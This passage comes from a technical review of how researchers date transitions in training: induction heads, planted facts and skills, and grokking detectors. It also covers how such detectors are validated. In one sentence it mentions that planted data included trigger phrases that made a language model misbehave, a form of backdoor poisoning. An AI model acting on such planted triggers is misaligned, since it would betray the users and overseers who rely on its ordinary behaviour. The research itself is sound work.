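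But the combined scores in this study aren't fully independent of behaviour, because they count only heads inside the circuit at each checkpoint, and the search selected those heads for their effect on the task. Before a model can do the task, the circuits found are generally meaningless, so a component could exist for some time without appearing in the score. The prefix-matching measurements avoided this problem by testing every head.

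### Features tracked between checkpoints

Changes in attention heads are easy to date because each head has a fixed position in the network. Many concepts have no fixed position, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks them with crosscoders. A crosscoder is a separate network that learns to describe the internal signals of several checkpoints with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can therefore compare the same feature at different points in training.

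They studied subject–verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For every feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct word would change if the feature were set to zero. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total over all the checkpoints compared. Three features from Pythia had these shares:

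| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The plural feature became important for agreement at some point between 1 and 4 billion tokens. The preposition feature did so between 4 and 286 billion, a range too wide to date the change precisely. The shares also don't show the size of the effects, since a feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others would score 1.00. Bayazit and colleagues reduced this problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

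Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for changes in accuracy and in the similarity of internal activations, so the checkpoint dates can't serve as independent references for every detector. In Pythia, agreement accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and they placed their early checkpoints within that rise. A detector based on accuracy or activation similarity would match these dates partly because the same measures were used to choose them. They trained crosscoders with three random seeds, but this only tests whether the crosscoder results are consistent, and a second Pythia model might learn agreement at a different time.

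OLMo's accuracy on agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its internal activations kept changing until 3 trillion. A detector based on activations could keep reporting transitions long after the model had learned agreement. Without evidence about which features matter for the task, nobody could tell whether those reports were false or marked changes that the accuracy test didn't measure.

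### How checkpoint spacing limits the reference time

Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at step 0, at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. If a mechanism is absent at one of them and present at the next, it could have appeared anywhere in that interval. The interval is nearly as wide as the 2.5-billion-token induction window in the full-scale models of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

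| Models | Nearby checkpoints (billion tokens) | Induction window (billion tokens) | Checkpoints inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models in that study | every 0.05 | 1–3 | about 40 |
| Full-scale models in that study, up to 16 layers | 2.1, 4.3, 8.6 | 2.5–5 | 1 |
| Pythia | 1.1, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 | 2.5–5, if the same | 1 |

One checkpoint inside the window isn't enough to reconstruct the rise, because it can't determine both the midpoint and the duration of a logistic curve. The small models don't have this problem, which is another reason to trust their dates more.

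Uncertainty about when a transition occurred also makes a detector's lead time uncertain. Suppose a detector fires at step 512 of a Pythia run, and induction heads are absent at step 1,000 but present at step 2,000. Even if the alarm time is exact, the lead is between 488 and 1,488 steps, or 1.0 to 3.1 billion tokens. If the alarm condition and the mechanism are both first detected at the step-2,000 checkpoint, either could have come first by almost 1,000 steps.

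Chen and colleagues looked for their two onsets in five public BERT runs. Syntactic attention had already levelled off by step 20,000, and the checkpoints were again too far apart to show when it had risen.

Researchers can date a transition more precisely by restarting from the last checkpoint before it and saving more often. Repeating steps 1,000 to 2,000 would take 0.7% of a full Pythia run. They would need the optimiser's saved state and the original data order, since otherwise the new run might go through the transition at a different step.

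### A transition found only in output statistics

More frequent checkpoints don't help when there is no independent evidence of the event. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked average word length, the numbers of correct and incorrect words, and vocabulary diversity, and compared word statistics with a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events. Several of these measures changed together as the output went from fragments to coherent words, although the loss curves showed no obvious transition.

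Hong and Hong argue that an artefact of scoring is unlikely because several continuous measures agree. But the measures all describe the same output, so they should change together whenever the model starts to spell better. A word also counts as correct only if every character is right, so the number of correct words can rise sharply while accuracy on single characters improves gradually, as in the ten-token task.

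The comparison with a Poisson distribution may have a similar problem. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. If each word in a sample is independently correct with probability q, the ratio of variance to mean for the number of correct words is 1 − q. The ratio therefore falls below 1 (sub-Poisson) simply because more words are correct.

The model may well have gone through a real transition, but Hong and Hong identify it from output statistics alone, without a mechanism or an intervention that could date it independently. If another detector fired 1,000 steps earlier, researchers could not tell whether it had fired too early, found a different change, or dated the transition more accurately than the output statistics had.

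## Skills planted in the training data

When experimenters plant a skill in the pretraining data, such as an invented fact or rule, they know its exposure time, the step at which the skill first appears in training. They still have to test successive checkpoints to find its acquisition time, when the model can first use the skill.

An alarm attributed to the skill is certainly false if it comes before exposure. An alarm soon after exposure is harder to judge, because it could be an early warning or just a reaction to unfamiliar text. The delay between exposure and acquisition depends on the dose (how often examples appear), the difficulty of the skill and the size of the model.

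The rule about early alarms holds only if the skill is new to the model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched the texts they planned to insert. Problem-solving rules are harder to isolate than specific texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, inserted synthetic maths problems, but a comparison model that never saw those problems still solved 39% of the one-step ones, compared with 4% for guessing, so an alarm before exposure could have been correct.

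### Gains and forgetting

In the standard experiment on single facts, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*) resumed training OLMo models from saved checkpoints and inserted passages about fictional entities. Each passage appeared either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and the repeats were either word for word or newly paraphrased. At every step, they measured the log-probability of a missing phrase in test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements.

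The log-probability rose after each exposure and fell until the next one, but only part of each gain was lost, so it climbed over the series. Each rise took several steps because the optimiser spreads a batch's effect over later updates. Forgetting was roughly linear in the logarithm of time, so the log-probability fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 after the peak as between steps 100 and 1,000. Gains from exact repeats were larger than gains from paraphrases but faded faster, and both ended at a similar level. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion, but pretraining the same model for longer made no clear difference to the gain.

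Later studies found the same pattern of learning followed by forgetting. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that the loss on individual batches fell immediately after training on them and then largely rose back. Wei and colleagues inserted texts only during the first quarter of training and found that the finished model had not memorised them. A planted fact can therefore need two reference times, one for when the model learns it and one for when the model forgets it.

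This pattern also complicates measurement. If exposures come every 100 steps and tests every 150, the tests fall alternately at an exposure and halfway between two exposures, which makes the curve zigzag. Testing a fixed number of steps after an exposure avoids this. The acquisition time could then be defined as the first step after which the score stays above a stated threshold for several exposures. Even so, a fact learned through small gains has no abrupt transition for a detector to find.

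### The plateau before factual recall

A plateau does appear when a model must first learn how to recall facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers only on synthetic biographies. Each invented person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and a university, described in constantly changing wording. The tests used sentence templates that had never appeared with that person in training.

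The dataset allows an exact calculation of the baseline, which is the loss of a model that knows the possible values of each attribute but nothing about individuals. With 200 equally likely universities, for example, the baseline for the university attribute is ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. The models reached the overall baseline quickly, stayed there, and then began to learn who had which attributes. The step at which the loss falls below the baseline by a stated margin is a well-founded acquisition time, because a model must know something about individuals to reach that loss.

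The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Doubling that number halves how often each person appears, so the models left the plateau after roughly the same number of exposures per person. Making some people more common than others shortened the plateau.

Zucchet and colleagues investigated the plateau by restarting training from scratch with attention patterns taken from a reference model at various steps. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it removed the plateau. Attention from the attribute to the person's name also grew during this period. The delay therefore seems to come from building a recall circuit, hidden progress that a detector might pick up while the loss is flat.

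This may also explain why Chang and colleagues saw immediate gains, since their models had already trained on at least 170 billion tokens of ordinary text and presumably had such a circuit. If so, planting a fact late in pretraining tests whether a detector responds to new content. Testing whether it responds to a new mechanism requires planting a skill that the model's existing circuits can't perform.

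### Doses that are too low

More training doesn't always make up for a low dose. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies with web text and varied the mixing ratio, the share of training data that the biographies supplied. These results are for 32 billion tokens of training:

| Model size | Biographies | Recall near zero | Recall improves |
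|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 320,000 | ratios up to 0.25 | steadily above 0.3 |
| 410 million parameters | 1.28 million | ratios up to 0.3 | to 80% at 0.4 |

At a ratio of 0.2, the smaller model recalled almost nothing even after 512 billion tokens and about 3,000 exposures to each biography. Between ratios of 0.8 and 0.4, the training time needed for a given accuracy grew linearly with the inverse of the ratio. Below 0.4 it grew much faster, perhaps faster than exponentially. Raising the model size at a fixed ratio also produced a sudden change. This change also appeared in the validation loss, so it wasn't an artefact of scoring exact answers.

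Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by limited capacity. A model that can't store everything does best to use its capacity where it lowers the total loss most, which can mean learning web text and none of the rare biographies. Chang and colleagues proposed that models fail to learn rare facts because they forget each exposure before the next arrives. One remedy that Gu and colleagues tested, training on a random subset of the biographies, doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it both leaves fewer facts to store and makes each one appear more often.

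These transitions occur as a setting is varied between runs, not during a single run, but the threshold still provides a close negative control. A run just below the threshold and one just above it train on the same kinds of text in similar proportions, but only one learns the biographies.

The number of exposures needed in one experiment can't be carried over to another. Sixteen exact copies of a biography were enough for Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model to recover a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt supplied most of the others.

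### Several insertions in one run

Pretraining is expensive, so two groups put many insertions into each run. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at once, changing 1.8% of the data. Their insertions included fictional facts, maths problems, answers to benchmark questions, random strings and trigger phrases that made the model misbehave. A comparison run used the same starting weights and the same batches without the insertions. Its validation loss was 2.6088, compared with 2.6100 for the run with insertions.

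Wei and colleagues released pairs of models at 1 and 8 billion parameters, with one model in each pair trained on data containing inserted texts and the other trained without them. The insertions were book passages, biographies, chats and test questions, and each text was randomly assigned to appear between 0 and 256 times. Random assignment matters because some texts are easier to learn than others. In six further runs, the insertions appeared only during a particular half or quarter of training.

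Both groups checked whether the insertions affected one another. Wei and colleagues trained three models with only one category of insertion each (copyright, privacy or test questions) and found that each behaved like the model with all three. Bordt and Pawelczyk used a test that needed less compute. For each experiment, they briefly trained a checkpoint on data in which that experiment supplied about 1% of the text, then measured the outcomes of the other experiments. They found no significant interference, though the method didn't suit their experiment on verbatim memorisation. The test can detect interference, since training on the answers to one science benchmark, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

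These checks compare how much the models learned. An insertion that only delayed another skill by a few thousand steps could pass them, so a detector study would also need to compare when the models acquired each skill.

To test detectors, Bordt and Pawelczyk's method for planting facts needs a dosing schedule fixed in advance. Their algorithm adjusted the dose of planted facts every 1,000 steps according to how well the model knew them, so a detector could appear to track learning when it was only responding to the changing dose.

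### A design with three skills and a decoy

Consider a design with three runs of 60,000 steps that share their starting weights and ordinary data. One run has no insertions. The low-dose run adds one example of each item per step once that item has started, and the high-dose run adds four. The items are:

- the employers of 200 invented people
- an invented arithmetic rule on numbers from 0 to 30, tested on new pairs
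- a marker word after which the text repeats a list backwards, tested on new lists
- a decoy that looks like the arithmetic rule but has random answers

The decoy's answers must change every time a question appears, since the model could memorise fixed ones. The lowest loss it can then expect on the answers is ln 31, or about 3.43 nats. The detector computes its statistic separately on test questions for each item, in all three runs. Here are some invented results:

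| Item | First exposure | Acquired, low dose | Acquired, high dose | Alarm, low dose | Alarm, high dose | Alarm, no insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 29,000 | 14,500 | none |
| Arithmetic rule | 20,000 | never | 32,000 | 20,300 | 20,300 | none |
| Reversal | 30,000 | 42,000 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Decoy | 40,000 | never | never | 40,300 | 40,300 | none |

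Comparing the two doses shows whether an alarm tracks exposure or acquisition. For the employers, acquisition comes 15,000 steps earlier at the higher dose and the alarm 14,500 steps earlier, so this detector seems to track acquisition.

For the arithmetic rule, the detector raises an alarm 300 steps after first exposure at both doses, although the low-dose model never learns the rule and the high-dose model learns it only 11,700 steps after the alarm. The decoy, which has no rule to learn, also sets off the detector after 300 steps. The simplest explanation is that the detector reacts to the new format. The model really does change as it learns what the questions look like and which answers are possible, but that change gives no warning that it will learn the rule.

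The reversal alarm comes before the model is exposed to the planted skill, so the skill can't have caused it. The same alarm appears in the run without insertions, which suggests that something in ordinary training causes it. The cause may be a natural transition that affects how the model handles lists, or a change in the learning rate.

A real study would repeat the runs with other seeds and swap the starting steps so that no item is always first. A run can easily include 50 decoys. If none of them triggered an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper end of a 95% interval). The actual uncertainty would be larger because decoys in the same run share weights.

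### Whether planted skills resemble natural ones

Planted skills are easy to score because they are mostly unrelated to the rest of the data. Natural skills such as grammar are learned from nearly every sentence and share components with other skills, so a detector that works on planted skills might fail on natural ones.

Some evidence supports this objection. When Wei and colleagues inserted test questions with their answers into the training data, the models memorised them but mostly did no better on other questions from the same tests, and did worse on those from WinoGrande. The models seem to have learned separate answers more than a growing ability.

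Other results suggest that the separation is incomplete. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model, trained on maths problems with up to ten steps, solved 7.2% of eleven-step problems, against 4.6% for the comparison model, a small gain that shows some transfer beyond the inserted problems. Gu and colleagues' biographies competed with web text for capacity, and the relation they found between model size and the critical mixing ratio also held for real facts from Wikipedia. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that training on synthetic data before ordinary text tended to make some natural in-context skills appear earlier, though not pattern completion. The sample was small, and the synthetic data was not mixed into the ordinary text.

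A planted skill may also barely change the total loss. If the skill makes up 0.02% of the training tokens and the loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats, the total loss falls by 0.0006, half the gap between Bordt and Pawelczyk's two models. A detector that watches the total loss would almost certainly miss this, but it might still catch the induction window, which left a visible bump in the loss curve. Planted skills are a fairer test for detectors that can focus on one skill.

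### Detectors tested on planted data

No published study appears to have scored stage detectors on planted skills, although one could be hard to find because relevant work is spread across memorisation, data contamination and interpretability research. Existing tests mostly check whether a model has trained on certain data, not when it learned from them. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) looks for harmful examples in fine-tuning data by comparing a model's internal signals. It reports nearly perfect detection when harmful examples make up 1% of the data, with no false positives on harmless fine-tuning. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes inserting benchmark questions up to 32 times to find the fewest insertions that a probe of the model's internal signals can detect.

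*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) comes closer on timing. With thresholds set in advance, it tested two generations of OLMo models. In both, a precursor of induction passed its threshold at an earlier checkpoint than induction did. But these public models learn induction from ordinary text, so there is no exposure time before which an alarm must be false.

Researchers could run part of the missing test on Wei and colleagues' public checkpoints, without new pretraining. One run inserts the texts only in the second half of training, so the model trains on 50 billion tokens before it sees them. Any alarm that a detector raised in that period and attributed to those texts would be false.

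## Do detectors agree on the timing of grokking?

Comparing the alarm times of several detectors on the same networks shows whether they respond to the same change. Two studies allow this comparison for grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra) tracks several internal signals through each run, and *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) compares three alarm rules. Both use one-layer transformers trained on 30% of an arithmetic table modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1.0, and both define the onset of grokking as the point when test accuracy reaches 95%.

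### Signals before and after onset

Mehendale and Chopra trained 30 transformers on addition for 25,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 250 steps, and 29 of them grokked. All 29 had fitted the training data by step 250, but their grokking onsets ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000. They used the seed that failed and six transformers with weaker weight decay as negative controls, since these memorised the training set but didn't reach 95% test accuracy in time. They also trained a simpler network without attention, using 15 seeds and five controls with random labels.

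The signal they studied most was effective rank. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. Dividing each value by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A matrix with k equal singular values has an effective rank of k. Singular values of 6, 3 and 1 give 2.5 instead of 3, because one direction dominates.

Other papers use the same name for a different quantity. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) squares the singular values first, which would give 1.8 in this example. It also dates compression to the first step after onset (90% test accuracy) when the effective rank has completed 90% of its remaining fall. Under that definition, compression cannot come before grokking.

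For the 29 transformers, the signals line up as follows. The effective rank is that of the matrix that feeds the feed-forward layer.

| Signal | Steps from onset (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss half-way down | −1,966 ± 647 |
| Effective rank starts its main fall | −1,888 ± 992 |
| Excluded loss half-way up | −1,026 ± 646 |
| Directions needed to preserve the outputs half-way down, in three of four matrices | −957 to −741 |
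| Test accuracy reaches 95% | 0 |
| Effective rank falls fastest | +905 ± 506 |

This order fits the account of Nanda and colleagues, in which the general mechanism forms first and the memorised part disappears later. But the table gives two dates for effective rank, about 2,800 steps apart, and only the rule for reading the curve differs. Whether rank loss comes before or after grokking therefore depends on the rule. Mehendale and Chopra also compared when the fall in rank and the rise in accuracy began. In 28 of 29 seeds, rank began to fall after test accuracy had first reached 10%, typically 1,750 steps later.

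The dates for restricted and excluded loss are less reliable than they look, because the search for each half-way point began only 3,000 steps before that run's onset. By then restricted loss averaged 2.09, less than half the 4.57 expected from a uniform guess among 97 answers, so its half-way point would come earlier if measured from a uniform guess. Searching only near the onset also limits how much the dates can vary.

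We searched nearly the whole of each run for the time when effective rank fell fastest. This time had a correlation of 0.99 with the onset, even though the onsets varied more than threefold. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that a related measure on the network's internal representations also stays high for most of training and collapses near the transition.

In the simpler network, by contrast, effective rank was a poor indicator of timing. It fell fastest 9,667 ± 3,320 steps after onset, although the onsets varied by only about 300 steps. Mehendale and Chopra traced this late fall to the optimiser, AdamW, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a tiny constant. Late in training, the gradients were so small that the constant determined the step size. When they made the constant 100 times larger from step 20,000 onwards, the effective rank ended at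 117.8 instead of 104.8, and test accuracy stayed at 100% either way. A detector based on effective rank would therefore have marked the time of a change in the weights that was unrelated to generalisation.

### Imposing low rank from the start

If rank loss caused grokking, forcing a matrix to have low rank from the first step should make grokking start earlier. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing the matrix as the product described earlier, whose inner dimension r caps the rank. Using a product changes the onset even without limiting the rank, so the right comparison is a product with no effective cap (r = 128). They trained five transformers at each setting.

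| Inner dimension | Feed-forward matrix: runs that grokked | Mean onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Mean onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (no cap) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

A finished transformer needs about 13 directions of the feed-forward matrix and 8 of the embedding, so caps of 16 or more leave enough room for the solution, but they still didn't help. The lower averages in the table are misleading because they leave out the runs that never grokked. At r = 8, for example, the average of 12,500 comes from the only one of five runs that grokked.

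Five seeds per setting can't rule out a small benefit, though. Assuming the two groups are independent, the difference between the onsets at r = 32 and r = 128 for the feed-forward matrix has a standard error of about 3,100 steps. The results are evidence against rank loss being a strong cause of grokking in this transformer, but a speed-up of 2,000 steps could have gone undetected.

In the simpler network, a penalty on the sum of the singular values lowered the effective rank well before grokking and delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. Rank loss wasn't necessary there either, since all five runs with ten times the usual weight decay grokked even though the effective rank fell by only 0.5% after onset. Nobody tested whether the transformer still groks when its rank is kept high.

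### One success in 63 attempts

Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether any signal could warn of grokking without using the test answers. Their main candidate was Fourier concentration, the wave score mentioned earlier. To compute it, they split a neuron's weights on one input number into waves, scale the waves' strengths so that their squares add up to 1, and sum the fourth powers of the scaled strengths. A neuron tuned to a single wave scores 0.5, because each wave appears twice in the Fourier transform, at frequencies f and p − f. Random weights score about 0.02 to 0.03.

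The alarm fired when a statistic rose three standard deviations above its mean in a baseline window starting at step 0. For each network and statistic, the results depended on the length of that window:

| Network and statistic | Baseline window (steps) | Early alarms | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler, Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
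| | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Simpler, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |

In the simpler network, the alarm on Fourier concentration fired as soon as the window ended, so its lead is just 12,500 minus the length of the window. The transformer alarms did not all fire as soon as the window ended, but they fired in every control. The last row covers only the nine transformers whose onset came after step 10,000, because the others had grokked before an alarm was possible.

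The gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, did better with a window of 5,000 steps. It gave a warning of grokking in all 15 runs and gave none in the five controls. This was the only success among the 63 combinations of statistic, window and threshold that Mehendale and Chopra tried on the simpler network.

Trying many combinations makes it likely that one will succeed by chance. If each of 63 useless detectors had a 5% chance of passing a test, about three would pass on average, and the chance of at least one pass would be 96%. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Mehendale and Chopra applied it to the nine tests in their replication of the timing results, and eight remained significant.

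The gradient norm's success is unlikely to be pure chance, but it may not reflect grokking. If alarms were equally likely in both groups, a perfect split between 15 test runs and 5 controls would have a probability of at most 1 in 15,504 on a single try, and about 0.4% over 63 tries. This calculation treats the runs as independent evidence, but the 15 test runs grokked at almost the same step, and the controls all differed from them in having random labels. When the curves within each group are so similar, a search over windows and thresholds can easily find one setting that separates the groups for reasons unrelated to grokking. The same statistic failed with both the shorter and the longer window, which makes this explanation more plausible. Mehendale and Chopra call the result exploratory.

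Testing the chosen setting on new runs would help. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes a spectral detector that needed no labels and had shown a lead of 34,200 steps in its first validation. In a confirmation test planned in advance, it fired on new runs that couldn't grok. Within individual runs, it had mostly been detecting the intervention used to change the time of grokking. The paper now requires at least five negative runs on each side of every split between tuning and testing. Even five is a small number, because a detector with no false alarms in five negative runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 45% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

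### Class distances, weight norm and slow gradients

Golwala trained transformers on multiplication with eight seeds, checked three statistics every 100 steps and compared each with its own value at step 3,000. An alarm fires when

- the class-distance ratio exceeds 2.5 times that value,
- the weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights, falls below 75% of it, or
- the slow gradient, a running average of the gradient over roughly the last 100 steps, falls below half of it.

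Golwala chose these thresholds on one separate seed and then kept them fixed.

To compute the class-distance ratio, Golwala groups the network's internal representations of test questions by correct answer. The ratio is the average squared distance between the groups' centres, divided by the average squared distance between each representation and its own group's centre. For example, if the representations are points on a line, with one group at 0 and 4 and another at 5 and 9, the centres are 2 and 7 and the ratio is 25/4, or 6.25. If the groups tighten to 1 and 3, and 6 and 8, the ratio rises to 25 although the centres haven't moved.

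| Seed | Onset | Class-distance alarm | Weight-norm alarm | Slow-gradient alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,300 | 4,800 | 5,500 | 3,100 |
| 1 | 5,400 | 4,400 | 5,700 | 3,100 |
| 2 | 5,900 | 4,600 | 6,800 | 12,400 |
| 3 | 4,700 | 3,900 | 5,200 | 10,500 |
| 42 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5,300 | 3,100 |
| 123 | 5,200 | 4,100 | 5,600 | 5,500 |
| 777 | 5,100 | 3,900 | 5,600 | 9,500 |
| 9999 | 4,200 | 3,500 | 4,700 | 8,500 |

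The class-distance ratio led the onset of grokking by 950 ± 250 steps, and the weight norm lagged the onset by 450 ± 200 steps. The slow gradient ranged from 2,300 steps before the onset to 6,500 steps after it.

Computing the ratio requires the correct answers to the test questions, so anyone who can compute it can also track test accuracy. In five further runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the ratio's alarm: 7% in one run, between 32% and 37% in three, and 99% in another. An alarm set at 30% test accuracy would therefore have come at most 200 steps after the ratio's alarm in four of the five runs, and it would not have required examining representations.

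Golwala ran no independent controls that failed to grok, so the false-alarm rates of the three detectors are unknown. The only runs that failed to grok did so after deliberate changes to training. When Golwala cut the learning rate tenfold as soon as the class-distance alarm fired, two of three runs didn't grok within 20,000 steps. Those runs can't be used to measure false alarms, because the alarm triggered the change that stopped them from grokking.

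Cutting weight decay when the alarm fired delayed the average onset of grokking from step 5,567 to step 16,267. Golwala takes this as suggestive evidence that the ratio tracks a condition for generalisation. But grokking in these transformers depends on weight decay, and no run cut it at a different time. Cuts at random steps would show whether the alarm's timing matters.

### Lead times created by the baseline

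Three of the slow-gradient alarms came at step 3,100, the first check after the baseline, so their apparent leads of 1,900 to 2,300 steps are just the onset step minus 3,100. The most likely cause is an unusually high baseline reading at step 3,000, since the detector relies on that single reading and is sensitive to noise in it. Using a median of several readings, as Xu's rule does, would reduce this problem.

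A fixed baseline can also hide a lead. In Golwala's runs, no class-distance alarm could fire before step 3,100, so the detector could not give a positive lead if the network grokked by then. With 40% of the table as training data, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the alarm came 500 steps later. With 50%, both came at step 3,100. Golwala suggests that with plenty of data the representations and the accuracy change together. That may be true, but the alarm could not have shown an earlier change in the representations.

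The class-distance ratio also has a baseline problem, because its baseline depends on the number of questions. Even if the representations had no class structure, the centres would differ by chance, and the ratio would be about 2/(n − 1) with n questions per answer. With 1,500 questions and 97 answers, that is about 0.14. Doubling the number of questions would roughly halve this baseline, so less real structure would be enough to exceed 2.5 times its value. Two researchers who used different numbers of questions could therefore get different alarm times from identical networks.

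Some of Golwala's prose also conflicts with the recorded results. In a single run on the composition of permutations, grokking came at step 20,200, and the paper's text places the weight-norm and slow-gradient changes at around step 12,500, some 7,000 steps after the class-distance alarm. The recorded alarm times are these:

| Detector | Alarm | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Class-distance ratio | 5,400 | 14,800 |
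| Weight norm | 7,600 | 12,600 |
| Slow gradient | 7,700 | 12,500 |

The text seems to give lead times as if they were alarm steps. The real gap between the first alarm and the other two is 2,200 to 2,300 steps. All three detectors fired long before onset. The weight norm, which lagged in every multiplication run, led by 12,600 steps here.

An early alarm on this task may also mark the earlier transition that Chughtai and colleagues found, when networks learn to tell even reorderings from odd ones. Nobody has checked whether this explains Golwala's alarms.

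### Order, offset and scatter

Agreement between two detectors has three parts. Order is which one fires first, offset is the average gap between their alarms, and scatter is how much that gap varies from run to run. Golwala's eight seeds give these values for each pair:

| Pair | Order | Offset | Scatter | Within 500 steps | Within 500 after removing the offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class distance and weight norm | class distance first in 8 of 8 | 1,400 | 400 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
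| Class distance and slow gradient | class distance first in 5 of 8 | 2,810 | 3,620 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Weight norm and slow gradient | weight norm first in 4 of 8 | 1,410 | 3,360 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The class-distance and weight-norm alarms never go off within 500 steps of each other. Subtracting the constant 1,400-step gap between them brings them within that tolerance in six of eight runs, so they probably respond to the same transition at different points. The slow gradient doesn't agree with either alarm, whatever constant is subtracted.

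The offset depends heavily on the detection threshold. The weight norm would lag more if the threshold were 60% of its baseline instead of 75%, and it might lead if the threshold were 90%. Scatter is therefore a better test than offset of whether two statistics track the same change.

The offset between the two alarms is less reliable than it looks from the eight runs used to estimate it. Correcting for it by 1,400 steps brings the alarms within 500 steps of each other in only three of Golwala's five further runs. The correction also fails on division modulo 97, where the gap was 3,600 steps in a single run. Random variation is considerable too, since runs with seed 42 grokked at steps 5,000, 5,900 and 6,400 in three experiments with apparently the same settings.

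Low scatter between two detectors doesn't show that either is right. Two timers set to go off at steps 4,000 and 5,400 of every run would have an offset of 1,400 and no scatter. One can test for this by dividing a detector's scatter around the onset by the standard deviation of the onsets. A timer scores 1, and a lower score means that the alarm moves with the onset from run to run.

| Detector and runs | Scatter around onset | Spread of onsets | Ratio |
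|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest fall in effective rank, 29 transformers | 506 | 4,116 | 0.12 |
| Fastest fall in effective rank, simpler network | 3,320 | 297 | 11 |
| Weight norm, Golwala's eight seeds | 200 | 469 | 0.43 |
| Class-distance ratio, Golwala's eight seeds | 250 | 469 | 0.53 |
| Class-distance ratio, five further runs | 601 | 717 | 0.84 |
| Slow gradient, Golwala's eight seeds | 3,532 | 469 | 7.5 |

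By this measure, the class-distance ratio follows the onset in the first eight runs but is only slightly better than a timer in the other five. Effective rank does best in the transformers, partly because their onsets are widely spread, but it fires too late to serve as a warning. In the simpler network, it does far worse than a timer.

Two detectors can rank runs equally well and still go off at different times, so a correlation alone would miss the offset between them. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* compared two alarms in small language models, one based on previous-token attention and one based on the training loss. Both alarms ranked 30 runs in nearly the order in which induction emerged, with the same rank correlation of 0.977. But the attention alarm went off a median of 975 steps before induction emerged, and the loss alarm a median of 50 steps before.

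Leaving out late alarms, by contrast, makes a lead look longer. The median lead of 1,068 steps quoted earlier for Wang and colleagues' detector covers only the alarms that came in time. The median across all alarms in runs that grokked is 574 steps.

Agreement can also come from how researchers divide the data. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, measures how far gradient disturbances spread and fits an exponent, D, to how that spread grows with network size. D is 0.90 before grokking and 1.20 after it. Because the analysis splits each run at its own grokking epoch, the two values show that the gradients differ before and after the transition but not that D would have located it. Each value of D also requires networks of eight sizes, so D can't detect grokking from a single run. The task, a logical function with four possible inputs, has no separate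 test set on which to observe delayed generalisation.

### No common test across testbeds

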